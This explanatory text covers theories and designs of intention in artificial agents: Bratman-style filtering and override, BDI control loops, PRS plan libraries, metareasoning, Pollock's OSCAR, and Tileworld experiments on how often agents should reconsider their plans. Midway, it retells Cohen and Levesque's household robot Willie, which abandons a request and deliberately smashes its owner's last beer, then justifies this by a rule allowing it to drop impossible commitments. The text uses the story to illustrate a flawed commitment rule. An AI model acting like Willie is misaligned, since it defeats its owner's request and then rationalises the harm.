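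Rao and Georgeff's logic seems to support the other side. Two agents can have the same beliefs about the world outside them and the same goal trees, which contain both a branch to Lisbon and a branch to the Pyrenees, while one agent's intention trees keep only Lisbon and the other's keep only the Pyrenees. No formula about their goals and those beliefs can distinguish the two agents, so nobody can define intention from those goals and beliefs within this logic.

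That proves irreducibility, but only for the attitudes the logic contains. The logic does not represent the strengths of desires, desires about deliberating, or which desire would move an agent when the time came. Ridge and Sinhababu rely on these features, and can reply that the two agents differ in ways the logic leaves out. Rao and Georgeff gave intention its own trees because Bratman's arguments had already convinced them, so their logic is not independent evidence that Bratman is right.

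Logic is better at testing a proposed definition of intention than at settling whether a correct one exists. Cohen and Levesque defined intention precisely enough that Singh could show, within two years, that their agents could not intentionally ring a bell twice. Philosophers could test Ridge's or Sinhababu's conditions in the same way if they first stated how desires gain and lose strength over time.

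The norms on intention are harder for these logics to represent. In both Cohen and Levesque's logic and Rao and Georgeff's, contradictory intentions for the same time are impossible rather than irrational, because no set of worlds fits an agent who has them. Ridge's definition also makes them impossible. A database, by contrast, can hold two conflicting entries until something revises them, and van Zee and colleagues' rules then determine which sets of intentions are acceptable. The rules do not explain why a person who leaves the conflict in place has made a mistake, which is what Bratman and Kolodny disagree about.

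## An agent design in which plans limit deliberation

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) describes an artificial agent whose plans serve largely to save it time. A logic that treats agents as perfect reasoners cannot show how plans do this.

The design brought together two research traditions, planning and decision theory. Planning programs could search for a series of actions that would reach a goal, but their designers usually assumed that the world would not change during the search. Decision theorists could say which of several options was best, but they took the list of options as given and ignored the time needed to compare them. A resource-bounded agent has to find and compare its options, and both take time.

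### From a new belief to a new intention

The agent has separate stores for its beliefs, its desires, the plans it has adopted, and a library of recipes that it knows about but has not adopted. It reasons in a cycle:

1. It updates its beliefs from what it perceives.
2. It generates options. A *means-end reasoner* looks for ways to fill in partial plans. It may do this at any time, but must do it when a plan is about to become means-end incoherent. An *opportunity analyser* proposes options in response to changes in the world, including ways to avoid new threats.
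3. A *compatibility filter* removes the options that conflict with the agent's plans.
4. A *filter override* runs alongside the filter and looks for signs that an option deserves attention anyway. If it finds one in an option that the filter has removed, it puts the option back and reopens the intention that the option conflicts with.
5. The agent deliberates, weighing the surviving options against one another in the light of its beliefs and desires, and forms an intention.
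6. It adds the intention to its plans, which changes what the means-end reasoner and the filter will do in the next cycle.

The override only reopens a question. The agent may weigh the new option and decide to keep its old plan.

The filter excludes fewer options when plans are partial than when they are detailed. If an agent intends to buy a book with cash, the filter excludes spending all its cash on lunch. The same lunch passes the filter if the agent has not decided how to pay for the book, because it could buy the book with a credit card.

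An agent may also have to abandon a plan that it no longer believes it can carry out. If the plan was a means to something else it intends, the larger plan now has a gap, and the means-end reasoner looks for another way to fill it. Otherwise, the desire that first led to the plan may prompt the agent to deliberate again when an opportunity comes up.

### Why the filter has to be cheap

Nadia was using a compatibility filter when she dropped the lift and the later train because they clashed with her lunch and her dentist appointment. This saved her time only because noticing a clash is much quicker than comparing journeys. Bratman and colleagues suggest a filter that checks only the place and time of actions, and rejects any option that overlaps with an intended action. Many such problems can be solved by algorithms whose running time grows manageably with the number of actions.

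A quick filter will make mistakes. A *leaky* filter lets through some options that conflict with the agent's plans, and a *clogged* one blocks some that do not. If Nadia's filter compared only times, it would be leaky, because it would accept a coffee in a distant city that ended five minutes before her dentist's appointment. She would waste time weighing the coffee, and if she still missed the clash, she would have two intentions she could not carry out together. If her filter rejected everything on the same day as the dentist, it would be clogged, and she would lose the lunch with Omar unless the override restored it.

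In an invented example, twenty options arrive in an hour, and all of them conflict with the agent's plans. Weighing each option takes 2 minutes. Switching to one of them would save the agent 10 minutes, and switching to any of the others would save nothing.

| Design | Time spent weighing | Time saved by switching | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh all twenty | 40 minutes | 10 minutes | Loses 30 minutes |
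| Let three through, including the good one | 6 minutes | 10 minutes | Gains 4 minutes |
| Let none through | 0 minutes | 0 minutes | 0 |

Ignoring every option leaves the agent half an hour better off than weighing them all, even though it misses the good one. Letting three through is better still, but only if the override has more than a 60 per cent chance of including the good one, because weighing three options takes 6 minutes. Three options picked at random would include it 15 per cent of the time, saving the agent an average of 1.5 minutes.

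The table leaves out the time spent on filtering. If the filter and override together took 12 seconds per option, they would use up 4 minutes and cancel the gain. If weighing an option took only 15 seconds, the agent could weigh all twenty in 5 minutes and come out 5 minutes ahead without any filter. *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* (Cariani 2024) quotes a similar remark by Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette that separate filtering may be redundant where deliberation is extremely simple. The case for the design therefore depends on deliberation being slow compared with the pace of events.

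### Rosie the repair robot

Bratman and colleagues call an agent *cautious* when a conflicting option triggers the override, and *bold* when it does not. They illustrate both with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie is on its way to fix a terminal with a faulty display. It assumes the picture tube has burnt out, intends to replace it, and has brought a new one.

In three of the scenarios, Rosie is cautious. In one, it finds that somebody has turned the contrast off, reconsiders its plan, and turns the contrast up, which is far cheaper than fitting a new tube. In another, it finds that the old tube is repairable. After a complicated comparison, it decides to repair the tube, which is slightly better than replacing it, but by then it could have fitted the new tube and left for its next job. In the last, the old tube is repairable but likely to break down again soon, so Rosie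 goes through the comparison and concludes that it should replace the tube as planned.

In the other three, Rosie finds a spare tube of a slightly different kind next to the terminal, ignores it, and installs the one it brought. This works out well if the spare is inferior. If the spare is slightly better and Rosie could easily have compared the two, it has missed a worthwhile improvement. But if comparing them would have kept Rosie from important work, it was right to ignore the spare, even though it installed the worse tube.

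| Situation | Does the option trigger the override? | Does deliberation change the plan, or would it have? | Is the change worth the time, or would it have been? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: contrast turned off | Yes | Yes | Yes | Caution pays |
| 1b: repairable tube | Yes | Yes | No | Caution does not pay |
| 2: repairable but ageing tube | Yes | No | No change | Caution does not pay |
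| 3: inferior spare | No | No | No change | Boldness pays |
| 4a: better spare, easy to compare | No | Yes | Yes | Boldness does not pay |
| 4b: better spare, costly to compare | No | Yes | No | Boldness pays |

(In situation 5, the option fits the agent's plans, so it goes straight to deliberation.)

In situation 1b, an agent changes its mind for the better but has still wasted its time. In situation 4b, the reverse, it reasonably keeps its plan even though another option is better, like Bratman's theatregoer, who saw the play although the concert had become slightly better value. Bratman and colleagues hold that an agent should not be criticised for ending up in 4b. A designer should try to keep Rosie out of 1b, 2 and 4a.

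### Why no design avoids every mistake

Bratman and colleagues say an agent cannot avoid all three, because measures against wasted deliberation make missed opportunities more likely. If picture tubes are expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever it sees another way to fix a display. This will save many tubes, but Rosie will also spend time on some that are about to fail. With a stricter override, Rosie would waste less of this time but miss some repairs worth making. If tubes hardly differ, Rosie should probably ignore spares, although it will then sometimes leave a better tube unused.

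An override that was always right would trigger if and only if deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change. Bratman and colleagues point out that an agent with this override might as well adopt the new option as soon as the override triggered, since the result of deliberating would be a foregone conclusion, and the override would then have replaced deliberation. Cariani concludes that an override can at best imperfectly predict what the agent would decide.

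This is not a strict proof, because a quick test could be infallible in a simple enough world. If Rosie cared only about price and every part had a price tag, it could always pick the better part at a glance. But deliberation would then be just as quick, and Rosie would not need an override. When deliberation is slow, a much quicker test has to ignore something Rosie would consider when deliberating, so the test will sometimes be wrong.

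Designers therefore have to decide which mistakes matter more in the agent's environment, and researchers later studied this question in simulations. Bratman and colleagues add that an agent might adjust its own override, making it less sensitive after too much fruitless deliberation and more sensitive after too many missed opportunities. The second adjustment looks harder because an agent that never weighed an option may not find out that it was good.

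### What should trigger the override

The 1988 design does not specify which options should trigger the override. One natural answer is those that are much more desirable overall than the current plan. Cariani objects that deliberation consists mostly of working out how desirable options are overall, so this override would take nearly as much work as the deliberation it is supposed to limit.

Cariani proposes looking at separate factors that contribute to desirability and that the agent can read off at little or no cost. An option triggers the override if it beats the current plan by a wide enough margin on any one of them:

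*d*(new option) − *d*(current plan) > threshold for *d*

Here *d* is a single factor, such as the cost of parts, and each factor has its own threshold. The agent compares an option only with its current answer to the same question, so Rosie would compare a way of fixing the display with its plan for fixing the display, not with its plan for the afternoon.

With a suitable threshold for the cost of parts, Rosie would reconsider when it found the contrast turned off, since turning it up costs nothing. It would also reconsider when it found a repairable tube, and so would still waste time in situations 1b and 2. It would ignore a spare that was only slightly better. The rule takes little computation because it never adds the factors together. For the same reason, it may not trigger the override for an option that is a little better in ten ways, and it will always trigger it for one that is very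 cheap but otherwise terrible.

### The generic BDI loop

Many later designs have no separate override. They use a function that decides, after each step, whether to deliberate again. Payne (2013), in *Practical Reasoning Agents*, builds up a general control loop for BDI agents in seven versions, the last of which runs roughly as follows:

```
B := initial beliefs
I := initial intentions
repeat forever:
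    B := revise(B, latest observation)
    D := options(B, I)
    I := filter(B, D, I)
    P := plan(B, I)
    while P has steps left and I is neither achieved nor impossible:
        carry out the next step of P and remove it from P
        B := revise(B, latest observation)
        if reconsider(I, B):
            D := options(B, I)
            I := filter(B, D, I)
        if P is no longer a correct plan for I, given B:
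            P := plan(B, I)
```

D stands for desires, which in this loop are the options the agent could pursue. "Filter" here means the step at which the agent chooses among its options and commits itself. Unlike the compatibility filter in the 1988 design, which was meant to reduce the weighing of options, this step includes that weighing.

The inner loop separates commitment to an end from commitment to a means. If the plan stops working, the agent makes a new plan for the same intention, as Nadia would if her train were on strike. It reconsiders the intention only when *reconsider* returns "yes". If the function always returns "no", the agent is bold and doesn't deliberate again until it has achieved the intention or found it impossible. (Cariani would rather call such agents stubborn, because changing a plan can also be bold.) A cautious agent deliberates again after every step, because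 its function always returns "yes".

Payne uses Cohen and Levesque's story of Willie, a household robot, to show how commitment can go wrong. Willie's owner asks for a beer, and Willie agrees but then decides to do something else. After a refit, it brings a beer that the owner has just cancelled. After another, it fetches the owner's last beer, smashes the bottle on the way back, and explains that it may drop any commitment that has become impossible. This rule, much like the one that ends the inner loop, allows an agent to drop an impossible commitment but does not forbid the agent to make it impossible. A compatibility filter would rule out smashing the bottle, because that conflicts with the intention to deliver the beer.

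For Payne, *reconsider* works perfectly if it triggers deliberation exactly when deliberation would change the agent's intentions. By this standard, Rosie was right to spend so long deciding on a slightly better repair, and wrong to ignore a slightly better spare when it had urgent work to do. Bratman and colleagues' standard is better because it also accounts for the time that deliberation takes.

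### Choosing plans from a library

The call to *plan(B, I)* is only one line of the loop, but it may involve a very long search. *Reasoning and Planning in Dynamic Domains*, which describes an experiment with a mobile robot called Flakey, notes that most autonomous systems had been designed to plan an entire course of action before starting it.

The *Procedural Reasoning System* (PRS), which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky described in 1987, avoids much of this search by selecting ready-made plans from a library. People usually write these plans. Each plan has a goal that it achieves, a context that must be true for the agent to use it, and a body that lists what to do. The body can contain further goals as well as actions. When the agent reaches one of these goals, it looks in the library for a plan that achieves it and fits the current situation. If several plans would do, it can use numerical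 ratings or higher-level plans to choose among them.

Payne gives an example from JAM, a system of this kind. Block 1 is on Block 2, and Block 3 is beside them on the table. The agent's goal is a tower with Block 3 at the bottom, Block 2 in the middle and Block 1 on top. A plan in the library sets three goals in order: Block 3 on the table, Block 2 on Block 3, and Block 1 on Block 2. The agent then proceeds as follows:

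1. Block 3 is already on the table, so the agent moves on to the next goal.
2. To get Block 2 onto Block 3, it selects a stacking plan, which requires both blocks to be clear.
3. Block 1 is in the way, so it selects a clearing plan and moves Block 1 to the table.
4. It puts Block 2 on Block 3, and then uses the stacking plan again to put Block 1 on Block 2.

The agent starts with a partial plan and fills it in later, much as Nadia did with her journey. Bratman and colleagues cite PRS as a system that acts on partial plans. The agent is quick because whoever wrote its plan library has already done the difficult thinking. If that person had listed "Block 1 on Block 2" before "Block 2 on Block 3", the agent would have found the earlier goal already achieved, taken the blocks apart to reach the later one, and stopped with Block 1 on the table. The agent's options are also limited to what the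 library contains, so, as Payne notes, it would have no options without plans.

### Treating thought as an action with a price

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald (1991) approached limited time by asking when an agent should think at all, rather than by starting from plans. They built on *bounded rationality*, which concerns how agents with limited abilities should decide. Schut and Wooldridge write in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* that the mathematician I. J. Good had already distinguished simply maximising expected utility from "type II" rationality, which also takes into account the resources that deliberation uses.

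Russell and Wefald's method is a kind of *metareasoning*, or reasoning about reasoning. At any moment the agent has a default action, the one it would take if it stopped thinking now. It can take that action or carry out a computation that might lead it to a better one. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, set out the calculation, which in words is:

Net value of a computation = expected utility of the action it leads to − expected utility of the default action − cost of the time it takes

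If any computation has a positive net value, the agent carries out the one with the highest. Otherwise it takes the default action.

Rosie's default action, for example, is to install the tube it brought. If comparing that tube with the spare has a 30 per cent chance of revealing a way to save 10 minutes, the expected benefit is 3 minutes. Rosie should therefore make the comparison if it takes 2 minutes, for a net gain of 1 minute. If it takes 5 minutes, the expected net loss is 2 minutes, so Rosie should install the tube without comparing. Even when the comparison is worth making, it will be useless 70 per cent of the time. Like the 1988 design, metareasoning does not avoid wasted deliberation, but it gives a principled account of when the risk is worth taking.

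Estimating the value of a computation also takes time, and Rosie cannot know exactly what the comparison would gain without making it. Russell and Wefald therefore have the agent consider only one computation at a time and value it as if the agent would act immediately afterwards. These shortcuts can cause mistakes. If Rosie would change its mind only after learning both the price and the expected life of the spare, looking up either one alone seems pointless, and it may never look up both.

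This calculation includes no intention. An agent that follows it will often stick to a course of action simply because thinking again isn't worth the time. But the calculation covers only what the agent should do next. It does not store Nadia's Monday decision until Friday or lead her to look up trains.

Schut and Wooldridge supply the missing part by combining the calculation with a BDI agent. The default action becomes the next step of the agent's current plan, and the only computation the agent considers is deliberating again about its intentions. The agent also has to know how its surroundings are likely to change. Metareasoning replaces the *reconsider* function, but the agent still has a separate store of intentions. Cariani doubts whether "metareasoning" is the right word for some versions of the approach, in which the agent only compares a few rough measurements of its surroundings.

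### Commitment without a rule of commitment

Boella (2002), in *Decision Theoretic Planning and the Bounded Rationality of BDI Agents*, uses metareasoning to try to analyze intention in terms of desires and beliefs, which Bratman thought there was little reason to attempt. In this model, desires are a utility function. The agent begins with abstract plans, such as "repair the display", each of which covers many detailed ones. It knows only how good the best and worst detailed versions of an abstract plan would be. As it fills in the details, this range narrows, but the plans lose value as time passes. When the agent expects further planning to lose more value through delay than it gains, it stops, and the plan it has reached becomes its intention.

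The same calculation makes the intention stable. Suppose Rosie is halfway through fitting a tube, and finishing is worth 10. It thinks of a different approach that might be worth anything from 4 to 13. If the worst version were worth more than 10, Rosie should switch at once, and if the best were worth less than 10, it should drop the idea. Because the range includes 10, Rosie would have to plan in more detail to find out which approach is better, which would delay the half-finished job. The new approach would also have to start from scratch. Carrying on will therefore often be best, although no rule requires Rosie to keep its intentions.

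This fills a gap in Sinhababu's account, on which Nadia stops intending to go to Lisbon whenever the Pyrenees attract her slightly more. In Boella's model, a slight change of preference need not affect her plan, because finding out whether it matters would take more time than it is worth. Boella acknowledges that an agent will keep switching if it keeps receiving better offers, and may never finish anything. He replies that each switch leaves the agent with fewer resources without having finished anything, so the next offer has to be much better to make it switch again. This makes endless switching less likely but does not rule it out.

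Boella has probably not eliminated intention. Two robots could have the same utility function and the same beliefs about the display, yet one could have settled on repairing the tube and the other on replacing it. The model distinguishes them by recording which plan each is carrying out, and this record does much of what an intention does. A reductionist could call the record a belief about what the robot is going to do, but would then face the same difficulties as the cognitivists. Boella's model better supports the claim that an agent can have stable plans without a special rule that makes them stable.

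Cariani thinks that reducibility matters little to an engineer, since adopted plans have their own role in the design either way.

### Pollock's planning agents

The philosopher John Pollock (not Martha Pollack, who helped create the 1988 design) also put plans at the centre of rational agency. In *Planning Agents*, he describes OSCAR, a computer model of a rational agent, and places it in the same family as PRS and the 1988 design. OSCAR differs from them mainly in how it reasons about facts and evaluates plans.

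Conventional planning programs need a human operator to list in advance what each action requires and what it changes. Pollock argues that nobody can do this without knowing what the plan will be. Feeding a cat makes it slightly heavier, which rarely matters unless the cat is sitting on a board that is about to give way. Pollock therefore wants the agent to alternate between planning and finding out facts, so that each new step of a plan raises the factual questions that bear on it. OSCAR does this with *defeasible* reasoning, drawing conclusions it can withdraw when it learns more.

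To evaluate a plan, the agent multiplies the value of its goals by the probability of achieving them and subtracts the expected cost of carrying it out. It then compares the result with those of competing plans. Pollock's later paper *Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents* argues that an agent should choose its actions by choosing plans that include them, but that it cannot simply rank plans by expected value or realistically hope to find the best one. One problem with ranking is that a plan to attend a meeting and have lunch may be worth more than a plan just to attend the meeting, even though the two are not rivals. Pollock's alternative, "locally global" planning, gives up the search for an optimal plan.

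Bratman and colleagues keep plans stable by filtering out options that conflict with them. Pollock instead recommends making plans that conflict with as little as possible, by leaving open the order, timing and details of their steps. For example, someone who plans to make espresso need not decide beforehand whether to grind the beans or fill the boiler first. A loose plan is more likely to leave room for a new goal. The two methods work well together, since a compatibility filter also blocks fewer options when plans are partial.

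Pollock's model treats intentions as a separate state from beliefs and desires. Hitchcock, in *Pollock on Practical Reasoning*, counts seven components in the model: beliefs, intentions, three kinds of desire and two kinds of liking. Likings are the agent's feelings about situations and their features, and they give it grounds for criticising its own desires. An intention records that the agent has adopted a plan. Pollock's intentions control action less strongly than Bratman's do.

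In Pollock's model, an adopted plan leads to action by producing desires to take its steps. The agent always acts on its strongest current desire. If the agent is rational, the strength of a desire that comes from a plan depends on how good it expects the rest of the plan to be. When Nadia should be leaving lunch for the station, her plan gives her a desire to leave, which competes with her desire to hear the end of Omar's story. On Bratman's account, she has already settled that she will leave, and she normally does so without reconsidering.

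Hitchcock finds it implausible that desires will have the right strengths. A survivor rationing the last of the food may have a strong desire to eat it now and only a weak desire to wait, yet act rationally by waiting. Hitchcock suggests that the agent must sometimes override its strongest desire because it judges another action to be better.

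## Simulations of when commitment pays

How often an agent such as Rosie should reconsider depends on how quickly its surroundings change and how long it takes to think. Since 1990, researchers have varied these two factors in simulations and measured how well bold and cautious agents do.

### Tileworld

Most of these simulations use Tileworld, which Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced in 1990. An agent moves around a grid, avoiding obstacles and pushing tiles into holes. Each hole is worth a number of points, and holes appear and vanish while the agent is walking or planning. According to Cariani, Pollack and Ringuette meant the grid to represent an office where a robot delivers messages.

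Their agent followed the 1988 design by Bratman and colleagues. In its more sophisticated version, it deliberated by calculating the "likely value" of each hole:

Likely value = points ÷ (distance from the agent to the hole + twice the distance from the hole to each tile it needs)

Suppose the agent is heading for hole A, which is worth 12 points and is 4 steps away. The one tile it needs lies 1 step from the hole, so its likely value is 12 ÷ (4 + 2) = 2. Hole B then appears. It is worth 20 points, but it is 6 steps away and its tile lies 7 steps from it, so its likely value is 20 ÷ (6 + 14) = 1, and hole A is still the better target.

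The filter override uses a quicker test that compares only points. It passes a new hole on for deliberation if the hole's value exceeds the current target's by more than a set threshold. With a threshold of 5, B passes, and the agent deliberates needlessly before continuing to A. With a threshold of 10, the agent ignores B. Raising the threshold therefore makes the agent bolder.

Later experiments measure or vary three quantities:

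- **Effectiveness** is the agent's score divided by the score it could in principle have achieved. If holes worth 500 points appear during a game and the agent collects 300, its effectiveness is 0.6.
- **Rate of change** is how fast the world moves on. In several of the studies, it is the number of steps the world takes for each step the agent takes.
- **Planning cost** is the number of steps the agent spends standing still each time it makes a plan.

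### Bold and cautious agents

In "Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents" (1991), David Kinny and Michael Georgeff removed the tiles, so an agent scored by reaching a hole. They compared a cautious agent that replanned after every step, an intermediate one that replanned after four steps, and a bold one that replanned only when it had finished its plan. They ran five games for each data point.

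An invented example shows why planning cost matters so much. If a hole is 8 steps away, and nothing changes on the way, the three agents take this long to reach it:

| Planning cost | Cautious (8 plans) | Middling (2 plans) | Bold (1 plan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 16 | 10 | 9 |
| 4 | 40 | 16 | 12 |

As expected, bold agents did better than cautious ones when planning took a long time. When planning was quick, the cautious agents matched them in fast-changing worlds, where bold agents often kept walking towards holes that had already disappeared.

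Five games is a small sample, but Schut and Wooldridge found the same pattern with 25 trials per setting. When planning took no time, their bold agent did better in slowly changing worlds, and the cautious agent overtook it at a rate of change of about 28. Holes lasted 600 time steps on average, long enough for the agent to make only about 21 moves at a rate of 28, and 7 or 8 at 80, the fastest rate they tried. On a grid 20 squares wide, many holes would therefore vanish before the agent could reach them.

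Kinny and Georgeff also tried agents that made a new plan whenever their target vanished. The bold agent then did best at every rate of change. This matters because it separates ignoring a plan's failure from ignoring other options, and the plain bold agent did both. It had lost its lead in fast-changing worlds because it ignored its plan's failure, and nothing in Bratman's theory recommends ignoring that. In Rao and Georgeff's terms, the improved agent is close to single-minded, whereas the plain one is closer to blindly committed.

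### Where the advantage peaks

Pollack came to think that the first Tileworld gave an agent too little to deliberate about. The agent's only kind of goal was to fill a hole, and it got the same score however it did so. In the enhanced version, the agent scores more if the shapes of its tiles match the hole. It can also stockpile tiles, and it has to fetch fuel from a gas station. It can carry several tiles at once, but doing so burns fuel faster.

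Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* used this version to test filtering on a much larger scale. The experiment combined 14 levels of commitment with 11 rates of change and ran 51 trials of each combination, for 7,854 trials in all. Each trial lasted 80,000 clock ticks, where one tick is the time the agent takes to move one square. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan, while the least committed one stopped to weigh every change it perceived.

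The most committed agent was more effective on average at every rate of change, though Pollack calls the difference "not enormous". To check whether chance could explain it, Pollack calculated a *t* statistic, which divides the difference between two averages by the amount that chance alone would typically produce:

| Rate of change | *t* | Is the difference significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (slowest) | 1.12 | No |
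| 5 | 3.15 | Yes |
| 10 | 5.73 | Yes |
| 20 | 7.00 | Yes |
| 40 | 3.16 | Yes |
| 50 | 2.26 | Yes |
| 60 (fastest) | 0.71 | No |

The difference between the two agents was indistinguishable from noise in the slowest and fastest worlds. In the slowest, scores varied widely because the agent was sometimes lucky enough to have time for every task. In the fastest, both agents failed at nearly everything, so neither could do much better than the other.

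The advantage also rose to a peak and then fell, which Pollack explains by two losses that both grow as the world speeds up. In a slow world, the agent usually has time to weigh the few new options that arrive, so a filter helps little. When options arrive faster, weighing them all leaves less time to act, and filtering helps more. But a filter also makes the agent miss some good options, and each missed success matters more in a fast world, where the agent completes only a small share of the available tasks. Past the peak, the loss from missed options grows faster than the loss from weighing every option.

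The trend was less consistent at intermediate levels of commitment. Some of the 14 curves cross, and beyond a certain point extra commitment brought no gain. Pollack's result therefore supports having a strong tendency not to reconsider settled questions, but it does not show that an agent should be as committed as possible.

Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agents caught up with the bold ones in fast-changing worlds, whereas Pollack's least committed agent never overtook the most committed one. This is probably partly because Kinny and Georgeff could make planning quick, while Pollack had deliberately given the agent more to think about. The two experiments also tested different kinds of commitment, which may make their results seem to conflict more than they do. Pollack's filter blocks options that conflict with the agent's plans but still lets the agent drop a plan it believes has become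 impossible. Pollack's committed agent was therefore more like Kinny and Georgeff's improved bold agent than their plain one, and the improved agent also did best in fast-changing worlds.

### Agents that choose when to reconsider

In all these experiments, the researcher decided in advance how bold the agent would be. Someone who builds an agent for a world that nobody has measured cannot do this. Schut and Wooldridge therefore built an adaptive agent, which decides at each step whether to deliberate again, using the calculation of the value of thinking that they adapted from Russell and Wefald. In Tileworld the calculation comes down to a short rule. The agent carries on towards its hole if

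distance to the intended hole < average distance to a square ÷ expected number of new holes

and otherwise deliberates. The right-hand side is a rough guess at how near the closest new hole might be. The agent doesn't check where new holes have appeared. It estimates how many there are from the rate of change and the time since it last deliberated.

In Schut and Wooldridge's world, a new hole appears every 150 time steps on average. Suppose the agent is 6 steps from its target, the average distance to a square is 10, and the agent last deliberated 10 steps ago. If the rate of change is 15, then 150 time steps have passed in the world since it deliberated, so the agent expects one new hole. Since 6 is less than 10 ÷ 1, it carries on. At a rate of 30 it expects two new holes, and since 6 is more than 10 ÷ 2, it reconsiders. If it were only 3 steps from its target, it would carry on at either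 rate.

Schut and Wooldridge ran each game for 15,000 time steps, with planning taking 0, 1, 2 or 4 steps. When planning took no time, the adaptive agent beat both the bold and the cautious agent at every rate of change. When planning took 4 steps, the cautious agent fell far behind, and the adaptive agent was about as effective as the bold one but moved much less, which is an advantage if moving uses fuel or wears out a robot.

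The adaptive agent's win is less decisive than it looks, because the bold agent it beat never replanned on the way to a hole, even if the hole had vanished. Kinny and Georgeff had already shown that a bold agent could improve by giving up on vanished holes. A fairer test would have included a bold agent that did so.

One of their other results is odd. They measured commitment on a scale from 0 to 1:

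Commitment = (steps taken before making a new plan − 1) ÷ (length of the plan − 1)

An agent that abandons a nine-step plan after three steps has a commitment score of 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25. The adaptive agent's commitment fell as the world sped up, as expected, but it also fell as planning took longer. Bratman's theatregoer, by contrast, had more reason to keep her plan when reconsidering was more demanding. Schut and Wooldridge explain that the world changes more during a long spell of planning, which makes it attractive to plan again sooner. The agent's decision rule also contributes to this result. Their general theory subtracts a penalty for the time deliberation takes, but neither side of the Tileworld rule includes that penalty. The agent expects more new holes after a long spell of planning, so it reconsiders sooner without counting the time this will take.

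Cariani objects that the quantities in the rule are somewhat arbitrary, since the values of holes and the distance to new ones also affect whether deliberation is worthwhile. Ignoring value did no harm in the experiment, where every hole was worth 10 points. If holes differed in value, the agent would abandon a valuable target as readily as a poor one. Cariani expects a filter that responds to what has changed to do better than any rule based on elapsed time.

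A simulated robot called Milou reconsiders on the basis of how well its plan is going. Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues (1999), in *Robots with the Best of Intentions*, describe Milou collecting potato crisps from rooms A and B of a food factory and taking them to a laboratory. One part of the program chooses where to go. Another does the steering, and ten times a second it reports how adequate its current route is, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the simulated run:

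1. Milou sets off for room A and after about 20 seconds finds the main door closed. The adequacy of its route drops to 0.
2. The steering program finds another way in, through a cluttered corridor. This route scores only 0.2, so Milou reconsiders where to go and heads for room B.
3. After visiting B, Milou tries A again and finds the door still closed. Adequacy drops again and Milou reconsiders, but it has nowhere else to go first. It keeps its intention and takes the corridor.

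Milou waits a few moments before reconsidering, so that the steering program can try to solve the problem first. When a means fails, the robot therefore looks for another means before it reconsiders its end. Parsons and colleagues offer the run as an illustration and did not compare Milou with robots that used other rules. They also point out that Milou reconsiders when it has trouble on the route but cannot recognise a new opportunity, such as an open door that would shorten the route.

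### Comparison with an optimal policy

These experiments show which commitment strategies do better than others, but not how far each strategy falls short of the best possible play. Simari and Parsons, in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, tried to measure that gap by treating Tileworld as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model of choice over time in which the best action depends only on the current state and expected future reward. An MDP lists the possible states, the actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each action in each state. A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

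The solution is a *policy*, which names an action for every state. One way to find the best policy is to calculate the utility of each state from the utilities of the states that may follow it:

U(s) = the highest value, over all actions a, of R(s, a) + β × Σ T(s, a, s′) × U(s′)

R is the immediate reward, T is the probability of moving to state s′, and the sum covers every possible next state. A computer starts with rough estimates of U and repeats the calculation until they barely change.

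An agent with such a policy does whatever the policy lists for the current state. Its earlier decisions play no part, so it is a thorough version of the momentary maximiser in the umbrella example. It will still usually keep walking towards the same hole, because each step closer makes that hole a better target, and someone watching might well think the agent was committed to it.

The difficulty is the number of states. On a grid *n* squares wide, the agent can be on any of *n*² squares, and each square may or may not contain a hole, so there are *n*² × 2^(*n*²) states:

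| Width of the grid | Number of states |
|---|---|
| 3 | 4,608 |
| 4 | 1,048,576 |
| 5 | 838,860,800 |
| 7 | about 10^16 |
| 10 | about 10^32 |

Simari and Parsons put the limit for an exact solution at a grid width of 4, or perhaps 5. For larger grids they simplified the problem. In some versions the agent considered only the nearest one, two or three holes. In another, four overlapping 4 × 4 grids formed a 7 × 7 window that moved with the agent. They compared these policies with Schut and Wooldridge's adaptive BDI agent, running each version 20 times at each rate of change.

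On a 7 × 7 grid, the policy that tracked three holes did best, and it beat the BDI agent even when planning took the BDI agent no time. One reason is that the BDI agent picks the nearest hole. When two holes are equally near, a good policy heads for one that is close to several others.

On a 20 × 20 grid, the BDI agent performed best, even though it took 2 steps to make each plan. It was far ahead in worlds that changed slowly and never fell behind. The gap closed only in worlds that changed so fast that holes vanished before any agent could reach them. Simari and Parsons conclude that the BDI approach is useful whenever a problem is too big to solve exactly.

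The conclusion is reasonable, but this comparison is weak evidence that commitment made the difference. The BDI agent could see all 400 squares, while the agent with the moving window could see only three squares in each direction, and a wider view usually helps an agent whether or not it keeps to its plans. A policy that tracks only the nearest hole would be a better comparison. By Simari and Parsons' own formula, it needs *n*⁴ states, which is 160,000 for the full 20 × 20 grid, fewer than they needed for an exact solution on a 4 × 4 grid. It would walk to the nearest hole much as the BDI agent does, without stopping to plan, but they did not include it in their comparison on the large grid.

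An agent with a policy must still decide when to reconsider the whole policy if the world changes in ways the policy did not allow for. In a 2015 project, van Zee and Icard gave an agent the best policy for its grid and then let the grid change. At each moment, the agent had to choose between acting on its old policy and working out a new one.

### When a plan and a policy coincide

Although the two kinds of agent store different things, they can behave in the same way. Simari and Parsons (2006), in *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, say that a plan *obeys* a policy if, in every state the plan expects to pass through, it contains the action that the policy lists for that state. They prove that if actions always have their intended effects and the agent can see the whole state, a BDI agent's plans obey an optimal policy as long as:

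1. it always chooses the goal with the highest reward;
2. it always chooses the plan with the highest reward for reaching that goal; and
3. it breaks ties in the same way as the policy.

Rewards here count for less the later they arrive, so a distant hole is worth less than an equally valuable one nearby.

When actions can fail, an agent has to choose both its goal and its plan for reaching that goal to maximise expected utility. This is hard for a BDI agent, because it normally chooses a goal before working out how to reach it. To choose the best goal, it would already have to know how much effort each one takes to reach and how likely the attempt is to succeed.

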